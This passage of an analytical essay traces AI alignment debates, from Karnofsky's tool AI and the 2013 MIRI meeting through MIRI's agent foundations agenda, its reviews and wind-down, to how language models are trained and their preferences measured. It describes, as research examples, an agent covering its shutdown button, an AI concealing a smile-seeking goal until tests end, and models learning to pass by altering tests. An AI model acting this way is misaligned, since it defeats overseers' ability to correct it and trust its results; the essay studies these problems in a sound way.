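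A designer might respond by having the program prefer plans that people understand and respond to well. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, to show what could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that the patient will certainly die soon. It predicts that the patient will despair and commit suicide, which would eliminate the disease at no cost. The answer is perfect by the program's measure, though the program has no malice and does nothing but display text.

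The example does not quite fit Karnofsky's original design. His program ranks treatments by how the patient would do if the patient took them, and announcing that death is certain is not a treatment. The program would choose that announcement only if it ranked messages by what happens after somebody reads them. Karnofsky made a similar point in the comments, proposing that a fixed routine, not driven by a utility function, should display the plan and answer questions about it. People would read the plan, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and then carry it out by other means. He thought this would let experiments, rather than theory, guide development.

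He had used AIXI, the mathematical ideal of an agent, as his example, and Yudkowsky used it in his reply. AIXI predicts its own sensory input by combining a vast number of programs, and nobody knows what the quantities inside those programs stand for, so a fixed routine would have nothing readable to display. If designers instead let the system choose words that people will understand, the program is again selecting messages by their effects. This is a real difficulty for systems whose reasoning is opaque. It is less serious where people can check an answer without knowing how the system reached it, as they can with a route or a mathematical proof.

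Yudkowsky's main conclusion was that deciding between a tool and an agent takes the same expertise as designing a Friendly agent. Somebody has to work out how much routing plans through a human improves safety, and he admitted that he hadn't made much progress on this. He also conceded that if the tool did not modify itself, its designers could skip the problems of self-modification. His reply therefore supports employing safety specialists more strongly than it supports having them study Löb's theorem.

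He was right that Karnofsky had a selective view of software. Cars adjust their fuel mix without the driver's input, and factory robots and trading programs act without waiting for approval. Engineers tend to remove the human when the drawbacks of human advice outweigh its benefits.

Yudkowsky responded to the 90 per cent estimate by asking how Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred capable people would all miss something, since human values are complicated but not infinitely so. He also denied believing that a proof would guarantee safety. He wrote that an AI might work if there were a proof that self-modification keeps its goals stable, and that doom is certain without any proofs. His denial weakens Goertzel's complaint that the institute demanded certainty, but he gave no argument for the extraordinarily strong claim that doom is certain without proofs.

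### When safety has to enter the design

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss MIRI's strategy. Amodei, by then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science, joined them. MIRI (2014) summarised their disagreements and published a 62-page edited transcript.

Muehlhauser, the head of MIRI, compared a safe AGI to autopilot software, whose engineers choose a different architecture from the start because they want guarantees about its behaviour. He then remarked that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", a kluge being a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work. By accepting that a kluge could lead to AGI, he had given up the claim that building AGI requires a theory of goals. He kept the claim that making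 AGI safe requires one, because he thought a kluge would have the wrong architecture for anyone who wanted guarantees.

Yudkowsky made the same distinction in an exchange with Amodei, who suggested that many dangerous designs might fail before doing any harm, because a badly made AI would misunderstand the world. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said that an AI can work without being safe.

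He believed that builders could use parts from an ordinary system in a safe architecture, but probably could not add a safe architecture to a finished system. A safe design has places where the designer doesn't care how a component works. For instance, if a component only suggests proofs and something else checks them, almost any program will do, unless it is a hostile superintelligence. Someone who starts with a large collection of components has never separated the places where errors are harmless from those where errors can change the whole system's purpose.

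Amodei asked at what point someone building an AI had to think about the system's overall goals. He imagined a builder fitting 80 modules together like Lego, including a vision system that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky's answer was less extreme than Amodei had expected. He was content to put a statistical vision module into a Friendly AI, as long as the module learned about the world and did not make decisions. He wanted rigour where the system modifies itself or chooses its policies, because an error there could permanently change its purpose. Amodei accepted the need for rigour there at once.

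Steinhardt proposed a sliding scale on which more safety research lets people add safety later in development. Building it in from the beginning takes the least technical work but requires persuading AI developers to work that way. Yudkowsky's view also fits this scale, though it sounds opposed to it, because he said that "an additional 50 years of research" might show people how to get something useful out of a system that had evolved its own rules for self-modification. The two disagreed about how much research a late start requires, and neither had any way to measure it.

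### Whether tests and inspection would reveal a bad goal

Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could make an AI robust, and that methods based on logic were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky trusted statistical guarantees only for situations like the tested ones. If you draw a thousand balls at random from a barrel, you know a good deal about the next ball from the same barrel. But a superintelligence would have options that no weaker version had during testing. He gave the example of an AI whose real goal is to produce smiles. It makes people happy in 10,000 trials because it has no other way to reach that goal, but once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it does that instead.

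Steinhardt and Amodei found the smile-seeking AI implausibly brittle, since it would need a detailed understanding of people to make them smile. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between smiles and happiness, and that only the programmers had misunderstood its goal. He thought false beliefs get corrected because "reality bites back". An AI that thinks things fall upwards will make bad predictions, which can alert it to the error. But if a fault changes a tenth of its utility function, its predictions stay as good as before, so it has no similar signal that anything is wrong.

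They then argued about whether an AI would form human moral concepts by itself. The test case was whether Terri Schiavo, an American woman in a persistent vegetative state, was a person. Steinhardt, Karnofsky and Amodei thought personhood was a natural category that an AI might learn. Yudkowsky disagreed, because an AI could predict what people do without distinguishing persons from non-persons. Steinhardt expected an AI to have such concepts anyway, if only to predict people, but agreed that nothing would connect them to its actions. Language models have since learned to discuss such questions much as people do, which supports Steinhardt's view, though connecting the concepts to a system's actions remains a separate task.

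Steinhardt also expected companies to work on this task, because customers would want AI to pursue goals that are hard to write down. He described programs that watched an expert drive and inferred how much the driver disliked bumpy or slippery roads, though the programmers had classified the roads beforehand. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general problem, Steinhardt didn't know of anyone. Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in 30 years. Learning goals from human judgements became a standard part of building AI in far less time than that.

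If testing cannot reveal a bad goal, people might still find it by looking inside the system. Amodei called the difficulty of this the "linchpin" of the debate, and Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI was much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. In one example, people ask a tool to design a facility that makes a malaria cure, and the design includes a small AI that would pursue the same goal by its own methods. Amodei thought an honest printout of the tool's predictions would expose the small AI, because the future would look different with it than without it. Yudkowsky feared that the component would appear in the printout as a "malaria curing efficiency modulator" and that the full explanation would be too long to follow.

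Yudkowsky based this fear on the history of AI, in which people first find an algorithm that performs well, then try to understand it, and use it anyway if they can't. In the same discussion he said that neural networks had "lost". Steinhardt corrected him, calling them "the hottest thing around". Steinhardt was right about the technology, but its success fits Yudkowsky's account, because companies deployed very large neural networks long before anyone could explain most of what happens inside them.

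### The shutdown button

Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI considered the Löbian obstacle a problem any AI would have to overcome. Yudkowsky said it might never come up in a real AI. He valued it because it was one of the very few problems in the field precise enough for other people to work on.

The conversation ended with an attempt to find a second problem of this kind. Yudkowsky asked for a self-modifying agent with a shutdown button that it has no incentive to remove. For example, an agent that wants to stack red blocks as high as possible has the same reason to remove the button as Omohundro's chess robot had to resist being switched off.

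Steinhardt first suggested a computer that checks an input every thousand instructions and halts if it reads a 1. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the computer, not of the agent running on it, and that the agent would build a computer without the check as soon as it could. Steinhardt then proposed that the agent should build the highest stack it can while always obeying the signal. But an agent can follow that rule and still cover the button with its hand so that no signal comes.

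Steinhardt accepted this. He thought the hard version depended on other problems, such as how an AI can represent itself as part of the world it reasons about, and that researchers should solve those first. He also thought classical decision theory was a bad framework for AI, so he doubted that a real system would resemble the block-stacker. They did agree that the way forward was to keep looking for a smaller problem on which the larger one depends.

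Karnofsky had told the meeting that researchers should work on these questions in a future laboratory where they could "poke" an AI, not in "our current laboratory of pure theory". Yudkowsky feared that once such a laboratory existed, too little time would remain to use it. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky later led, gave MIRI grants despite his doubts.

### AI as a collection of services

Karnofsky's tool was a single program that could answer anything. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead described general intelligence as a growing collection of services, such as translation and engineering design. One of these services would be developing new ones. One system might design better training methods, another might use them to produce a better translator, and people would decide which products they wanted. AI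 could then speed up its own progress without any program rewriting itself.

In this model, agents are one product among many. Drexler argued that self-modifying agents would become easier to build but less worth building, because by then other services would already do whatever people wanted agents to do. He also drew a distinction about advice that Viliam_Bur's example blurs. A system can look for the actions that would have the best results if the client took them, without also trying to influence which one the client takes. He thought there were risks that competition might favour advice that appeals to people for bad reasons and that services might help somebody build a dangerous agent, and he saw a further risk in that nobody yet knew enough about how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

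The first AI systems with very broad abilities looked like tools, since they were chatbots that answered questions and then waited. In 2023 a LessWrong post, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, asked who had been right. It quoted the opposite forecast from the writer Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that tools would be less intelligent, efficient and economically valuable than agents. One answer to the post called both sides "fairly wrong", because AI had become much more general than the tool camp expected but remained "extremely non-agentic".

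That verdict was out of date within a few years, once developers had turned the question-answering models into agents that write software, use computers and work through long tasks. The basic method is the one Tallinn described in 2011. A very short program prompts the model for its next action, carries it out, returns the result to the model, and repeats. Companies have also trained their models to work this way.

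Karnofsky was right that tools would come first, and that building them would not require anyone to write out a utility function or let a program redesign itself. Yudkowsky told the 2013 meeting that an oracle with no goals might take 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. That estimate now looks badly wrong, unless chatbots turn out to have had goals of their own. But Karnofsky and Drexler both underestimated how much people would want agents, and people turned to them sooner than Karnofsky expected.

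This also weakens the claim that tools would make the theory moot. Karnofsky's argument depended on a period in which tools were good enough to solve the problem of Friendliness and people were not yet running agents. Because the loop is so easy to add, people can run a model that does serious research on goals as an agent almost immediately. Nobody has yet used a tool to produce a finished theory of Friendliness.

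Muehlhauser's forecast of a kluge was the best made at the 2013 meeting. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, which he leads. The company builds its AI from large neural networks that nobody fully understands. Like its competitors, it does much of its work on a model's goals after the model has learned most of what it knows. On Steinhardt's scale, this is late to add safety and requires a great deal of research.

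## MIRI's agent foundations programme and its critics

At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky complained that very few problems in AI safety were precise enough for other people to work on, and in December 2014 MIRI published a list of such problems. According to MIRI's 2024 history of its strategy, its founders had set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities of people who cared about such risks. In 2013 it made mathematical research its main work.

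### What the 2014 agenda promised

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) asks three questions. How can people create an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it? How can they specify good goals formally? And how can they make sure the agent helps its programmers correct it, since early versions will contain mistakes?

Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, and Benya Fallenstein thought the programme's questions needed answers to make a superintelligence safe, but not to build one. They wrote that a system made of poorly understood tricks might become superintelligent, but that people would probably be unable to align it afterwards.

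Soares and Fallenstein argued that testing could not replace theory. In 2002 two researchers had reported on a program that designed circuits by trial and error. When told to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, the program used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this trick in a simulation that left out everything the designers thought irrelevant, and Soares and Fallenstein expected a more intelligent system to find stranger tricks. They therefore wanted an exact statement of the problem a system should solve and an explanation of why that particular system would solve it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but they thought people could work on the statement immediately.

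Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of moves and replies. No computer can search that tree, but programmers who know the ideal know what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to describe a similar ideal for general intelligence. This is harder because the rules of chess already define winning. An agent in the real world has no such rules, and much of the agenda was an attempt to write them.

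MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists a supporting paper for each of six topics:

- Realistic world-models. Suppose an agent wants as much diamond as possible, and its designers have defined diamond as an arrangement of carbon atoms. If the agent's best model of the world turns out to be quantum mechanics, it must work out what in that model counts as an atom.
- Decision theory, the study of which action is best, including when others can predict what the agent will do.
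- Logical uncertainty, or how confident an agent should be in a mathematical statement that it has no time to prove.
- Vingean reflection, or how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The Löbian obstacle belongs here.
- Corrigibility, which means accepting correction. The shutdown button is an example.
- Value learning. An agent that learns values from labelled examples could end up like Yudkowsky's smile-seeking AI, so it should notice what its examples leave open, and ask.

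Soares and Fallenstein chose topics on which people could make progress immediately, few others were working, the results would help with alignment more than with AI in general, and the work would be unsafe to hand over to an AI. They admitted that decision theory and logical uncertainty might help people build intelligent systems of any kind. They argued against waiting for AI to do the work because nobody can safely delegate a problem to a machine that has an incentive to deceive them, least of all the problem of removing that incentive.

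### Cannonballs and embedded agents

Many readers thought this mathematics had nothing to do with AI. Yudkowsky replied with "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a dialogue on MIRI's website set in a world that has aeroplanes but neither Newton's physics nor calculus. One character, Alfonso, thinks a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing the rocket's nose at it and steering. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, answers that nobody can draw the path such a rocket would take, even if Earth had no air.

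Beth's institute studies how fast an ideal cannon must fire a ball for it to circle a perfectly round Earth forever. Alfonso objects that no one will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. The cannonball problem stands for tiling agents. The institute's odd interest in adding up tiny vectors, which in our world became calculus, stands for logical uncertainty.

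An earlier version, published as an essay by the Future of Life Institute, distinguishes this work from building a rocket powerful enough to leave the Earth and from choosing where on the Moon to land. The AI equivalents are making a system capable and deciding what goals it should have.

The dialogue explains very well what MIRI thought it was doing, but it is a much weaker argument that the work was necessary. The reader knows that simple laws of motion exist and that Beth's institute will find them if it keeps going, but nobody knows whether there are similar laws for agents to be found. Alfonso's plan to steer along the way fails because fins don't work where there is no air, but MIRI and its critics disagreed about whether people would similarly lose their ability to correct an AI. Beth also doesn't explain why her world can't learn from the first few rockets that miss. MIRI needed a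 separate argument for that, which was that the first serious mistake with an AGI might be the last.

In 2018, MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant reorganised the agenda in "Embedded Agency" around the idea that a real agent is part of the world. Standard theory treats an agent as if it stood outside the world and exchanged signals with it. According to MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), an embedded agent has no crisp boundary, is smaller than its environment, has to reason about itself, and may have parts that work at cross purposes.

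Demski and Garrabrant derived four subjects from this. Decision theory is puzzling for an agent that knows its own program, because the agent might work out what it is going to do, and it is then unclear what it means to consider doing something else. Embedded world-models represent a world too big for the agent to hold in full. Garrabrant put logical uncertainty and problems like the one about diamond under this heading in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). Robust delegation covers trust between an agent and its successors, and between people and the AI they build.

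The fourth subject, subsystem alignment, is the closest to modern AI. If a designer searches through many programs for one that does well at a task, the program selected may have a goal of its own. Soares gave the example of evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans use birth control. He concluded that people don't need a clear concept of optimisation to "hill-climb" their way to AGI, since evolution had none, but that they may not like the resulting AGI's goals.

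### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky was executive director, evaluated this research in 2016. It asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff. Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, read the four written papers, with two advisers assigned to each. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also served as outside reviewers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make AI safer.

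Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers' discussion suggested that the papers together amounted to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. One exception was a paper on a theorem prover that can reason about its own logic, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers mostly doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

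Steinhardt and Amodei had both argued against Yudkowsky in 2013, so they already had opinions when they read the papers. But the outside reviewers were no more impressed than they were. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest and had worked with MIRI, was the most optimistic of the advisers.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews were weak evidence of whether it had, and almost nobody outside the institute could check its work, which is a serious problem for a theory that other people are supposed to use.

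Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000 for one year, having decided against $1.5 million a year for two years. It cited its own uncertainty, the small number of people working on the problem, and MIRI's early work in explaining the danger of misaligned AI. MIRI (2016) announced that the grant was still the largest it had ever received. The following year Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* gives as a main reason a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical overall, but now thought it much clearer that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. In February 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years.

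### Dewey's doubts and Soares's answers

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the agenda's first four topics. He accepted much of the case for it, agreeing that existing theories of ideal agents were unsatisfactory, that some mistakes in an advanced AI would be catastrophic, and that people might be unable to intervene after a certain point. But he gave only about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help people build aligned AI, even if they did little other alignment research. When he allowed for other research, his estimate fell to about 10 per cent.

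Dewey could find no case in which a complete description of an ideal agent had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. The obvious candidate, AIXI, had inspired a couple of researchers he knew but had not made their systems safer. Soares answered that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field already had, and pointed instead to Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes, whose theories engineers use all the time. Bayes's theorem does help people see why a learning method works. But it does one job in many kinds of system, which is more modest than describing a whole agent, and it has not made neural networks easy to understand.

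Dewey also took it as a bad sign that so few AI researchers supported the work, when several had taken up MIRI's other topics, such as corrigibility and value learning. His own counterexample was MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was a real step forward in philosophy, though few philosophers had noticed it. Soares later wrote that most people in AI safety looked at MIRI "kind of funny" when it got excited about logical induction. Neglect is therefore weak evidence, but Dewey also relied on advisers who had read the papers.

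He placed most weight on an alternative, training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He drew on Christiano, who argued that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of its users to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. If it starts out roughly right, it will ask questions, accept corrections and can improve from there. The 2014 agenda had repeated Yudkowsky's answer to part of this, that an AI can know what people want without wanting it. Christiano's argument therefore works only if training makes the AI's rough understanding of what people want control what it does.

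Dewey had summarised MIRI as believing that even minor mistakes in an advanced AI would probably cause catastrophe. Soares corrected this, saying that he expected any large program to contain plenty of harmless flaws and that nobody needed to prove an AGI safe before running it. He worried about early decisions that look small but are hard to undo. The designers of the programming language C made such a decision in the early 1970s, when they chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this still causes security holes. Soares thought that if a careful team failed, it would most likely either get stuck before reaching AGI or see plainly that its system was misaligned and not know how to fix it. Yudkowsky had taken a much stronger position in 2012, when he said that doom was certain without proofs.

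Dewey hoped that if ignorance of the foundations was dangerous, some of the trouble would show up in weaker systems, and researchers could then return to the theory. Soares replied that a way to direct a system's thinking at the right problem would be particularly hard to improvise late in development. That is a reason to start some research early, but not a particular reason to start with logical uncertainty.

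### Whether there is a theory to find

Christiano argued in 2016 that people might build AGI by scaling up existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and called this "prosaic" AI. He thought researchers could start studying how to align such systems immediately, because early versions already existed, and that if alignment proved impossible, the world would have good reason to want to know in advance. Before MIRI's agenda appeared, Sotala's *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* had made a similar point and urged safety measures for the messy systems that other teams were likely to finish first.

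MIRI accepted much of the forecast, but argued in 2018 that an AGI built on the principles of current systems would be too opaque to align in practice, however much people improved its reliability. Christiano's forecast has held up very well so far, as has Muehlhauser's forecast of a kluge. That answers what people would build, but it is still unknown whether the methods for aligning it will work on much stronger systems.

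Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who later worked at OpenAI, raised a deeper doubt in 2018. He suspected that MIRI thought of rationality as being like momentum, which a short equation captures exactly. He thought it might be more like the fitness of an animal. Biologists can say useful things about fitness, but they have no equation for how fit a given antelope is, because that depends on so many details of its body and surroundings.

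How badly this damages the programme depends on what the theory was for, which its defenders had not made clear. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) separated four arguments that people had been mixing up. The most modest is that we can learn some things relevant to safety from the research. A second is that people must become less confused about agency before they can align any AI. A third is that they need a theory exact enough to build one aligned agent from scratch. The most ambitious is that they need a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, including one whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

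Ngo's doubt counts against the arguments about building and predicting, because both need a precise theory. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build further layers of theory on top of it, as economists tried to do when they derived inflation and recessions from individual choices. An imprecise theory works more like a good analogy, but it could still make people less confused, so the second argument could hold even if Ngo is right. Demski expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up.

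The difference between building agents and predicting their behaviour has become more important since companies committed to neural networks. A theory of how to build one well-understood agent helps only if somebody builds that agent and people use it instead of others. A theory that predicted any agent's behaviour would apply to existing systems, as the adjustment claim requires. Such a theory is much harder to develop because it must cover every design, not just a convenient one.

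### Deconfusion, secrecy and the 2020 admission

MIRI settled on the argument about confusion. In the 2018 update, Soares defined "deconfusion" as becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. A ten-year-old who asks what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. Students today can avoid this confusion because Georg Cantor and others resolved it. On this view, it didn't matter that no engineer used logical induction, because the work had produced a sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, which nobody could write down a few years earlier.

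It is a reasonable account of how basic science works, but it makes progress hard to judge from outside, since the main evidence is that the researchers feel less confused, and people can feel that way about a mistaken theory. Soares conceded that, for now, MIRI's evidence consisted mostly of abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

The same update described research that MIRI had begun in 2017 alongside agent foundations. MIRI was looking for a new basis for optimisation, as general as the gradient descent that trains neural networks but transparent from the start. Engineers would write software, much of it in Haskell, to test the researchers' intuitions. MIRI would also keep most new results secret by default. Soares explained that insights into alignment might help people build more powerful AI, and that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this. The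 drawbacks he listed included less feedback from other scientists and more difficulty raising money.

MIRI had enough money, spending more than $7.4 million in 2020, up from $1.65 million in 2015. Open Philanthropy alone gave it $4.38 million that year. But MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. Because of the secrecy, nobody outside MIRI could help him decide.

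This was not an admission that agent foundations had failed. Garrabrant and others continued that work, and MIRI published two new frameworks the same year. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames let us draw the line between an agent and its environment in different ways for different purposes. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with an agent whose hypotheses may all be false, as an agent smaller than its world should expect. Neither is as useful in practice as Shannon's tree was to chess programmers.

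### A verdict on the theory or on the time left

In 2023 MIRI changed its plan again. Its main aim was now to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and it gave research a lower priority than policy and public communication. The agent foundations team left the institute at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time because AI was advancing so quickly.

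In most of its statements, MIRI likewise blames a lack of time. Soares had written in 2020 that alignment research has a deadline, so researchers who are progressing too slowly should give up and try something else. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

Lack of time does not seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, a halt should make the research attractive again. A reader of the newsletter asked why, if the point of a pause is to use the extra time, MIRI did not pay people to work on the problems that must be solved before the pause ends. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. He thought it good, on balance, that the work existed.

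Another part of the explanation, according to a footnote to the 2024 strategy, is that Soares and Yudkowsky both believed humanity should not attempt to solve alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted to leave the problem to more intelligent successors, perhaps human minds running on computers. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities and thought research was what MIRI did best.

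MIRI's leaders gave up on their own programme mostly because it was slow, and that slowness is evidence about the theory as well as the deadline. Ten years of work, well funded towards the end, had produced precise statements of several problems and partial solutions to some. In 2018 Soares announced that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem and promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually". Seven years later Demski and his colleagues were still looking for a satisfying account of trust between an agent and its successors. None of this refutes the theory, since calculus also took a long time to develop.

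MIRI never withdrew the safety claim. Its leaders still thought that building AGI without understanding it would be disastrous, but they no longer expected the understanding to arrive in time, so they concluded that nobody should build it. Yudkowsky and Soares made this case to the general public in a 2025 book. The position is consistent, but it depends much more on the premises about takeoff and correction than the case for a research programme did, because a halt would require far greater sacrifices.

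### Who carries on

The team's members planned to continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. Supporters were discussing an umbrella organisation that would host individual researchers without making them agree on a common plan. ALTER (2024), an Israeli organisation, reported that its American sister project had hired Appel and another researcher to work on "learning-theoretic" safety, the attempt to prove what learning agents will and won't do.

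The work continued with Demski's 2025 paper on trust and the 2026 theorems of Moser and colleagues about gates for self-modification. Developers already use such gates, so the purpose of this research has shifted somewhat towards existing AI.

One of the people helping the team find a new home in 2024 hoped that AI would soon speed up this kind of research, and wanted the field to be ready. That hope conflicts with the 2014 agenda, which included only problems that people could not safely delegate to AI. The hope may be partly justified, because an AI could do much of the work of proving theorems, but somebody would still have to judge whether its definition of "corrigible" captures what people wanted.

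AI companies have shown little interest in agent foundations. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of the companies' published safety papers, put only two under "safety by design", a heading that covers agent foundations and other searches for stronger theoretical reasons to expect safety. No company has reported using a theorem from MIRI's programme to train a released model. MIRI said in 2018 that machine learning researchers didn't use logical induction and were not supposed to. The problems MIRI worked on have had more influence than its theorems. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI took up corrigibility and value learning, and Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with making the alignment problem clearer and better known.

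## Large language models: goals measured and adjusted after training

The companies that built the most general AI systems so far made little use of MIRI's theorems. A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program sets using enormous amounts of text. Nobody writes a goal system for it, but if developers give a trained model a task and tools, it will often work towards the result for hours and change its plan when something fails. People can therefore test all three claims on real systems, although the safety claim is mainly about much more capable ones.

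### How a text predictor comes to pursue tasks

In the first stage of training, the model receives the start of a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If "The capital of France is" is followed by "Paris", the error is about 2.3 if the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if it gave 0.9. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

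People write with purposes, so a model that predicts text well has to represent those purposes. For example, the next line of a tenant's complaint to a landlord is easier to predict if the model represents what the tenant wants. A model trained only to predict text has learned about many goals without consistently pursuing any one of them, and it will continue a murderer's monologue as readily as a nurse's notes.

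Developers then train the model on sample conversations in which an assistant gives good answers. The arithmetic is the same, but the model now learns to predict one particular character. Next, raters (people or other models) compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a second network that gives each answer a score *r*, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). If A scores two points more than B, raters should prefer it about 88 per cent of the time. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

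In reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as fixing software bugs. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed. This is how it learns to look for a missing file or try another method after an error. It may also learn to pass by altering the tests, since the training program rewards that too unless someone has ruled it out.

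Finally, some developers train the model on a written description of the character they want it to have. In practice the stages overlap. Anthropic's researchers have trained a model on documents about Claude's character before using sample conversations and reinforcement learning.

A model trained this way has no equivalent of the counter in Omohundro's chess robot. The reward is a number that the training program uses to change the parameters, and the model need not represent it or aim to increase it. Whatever goals the model has are spread through its parameters and depend partly on the instructions it has just received. It is safest to say that the model acts as if it had goals, and to test how steady they are.

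Some theory did go into this. Statisticians have used the rating formula since the 1950s, and reinforcement learning has its own mathematics of expected reward. That mathematics explains how to raise a score, but not what the trained system will pursue when nobody is scoring it or what it would do if it could rewrite itself. Yudkowsky, Wang and Schmidhuber each tried to work that out in their own way. The models became more capable because developers used more data, more computing power and better training methods.

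A defender of the building claim could reply that a general intelligence must manage its own goals, and that the models learned to do this from text written by people who can. That may be true, but it would mean that the machine needs this skill, and that its builders can build it without a theory of the skill.

### How general the models are

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that the model scored 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to complete. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's. The best AI agent scored 2.5 per cent when researchers introduced the index in October 2025. Before its release, Fable 5.2 solved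 two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

People still disagree about whether this is AGI, largely because they define the term differently. Everitt, Lea and Hutter's 2018 definition required a system to equal human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks, and such a system arguably exists. If AGI must be able to do anything a human can do, it does not exist, since Fable 5.2 still falls short on most of the freelance projects. Wang's definition makes adaptation central, and a model whose parameters stay fixed while people use it adapts only within its current task.

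If these models count as AGI, it was built without a theory of goals, and the building claim is false. If they don't, anyone defending the claim has to argue that the remaining progress requires such a theory even though the progress so far did not. That is possible, but it is hard to see when a theory would become necessary, since the index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in thirteen months without one.

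### Preferences worked out from choices

If nobody wrote down a model's goals, people have to infer them from its behaviour. Mantas Mazeika and his colleagues tried this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) to find out whether language models only repeat opinions from their training text or have a consistent set of values that shapes their decisions.

They gave each model hundreds of short descriptions of outcomes, two at a time, and asked which it preferred. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because models often favour whichever comes first. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with some uncertainty attached. In this kind of statistical model, the chance of choosing outcome A over outcome B is

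Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>)/√(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much its utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If A's average is one unit higher than B's and both outcomes have a σ of 1, the model should choose A about 76 per cent of the time. If no set of utilities fits the choices, the model does not have consistent preferences over these outcomes.

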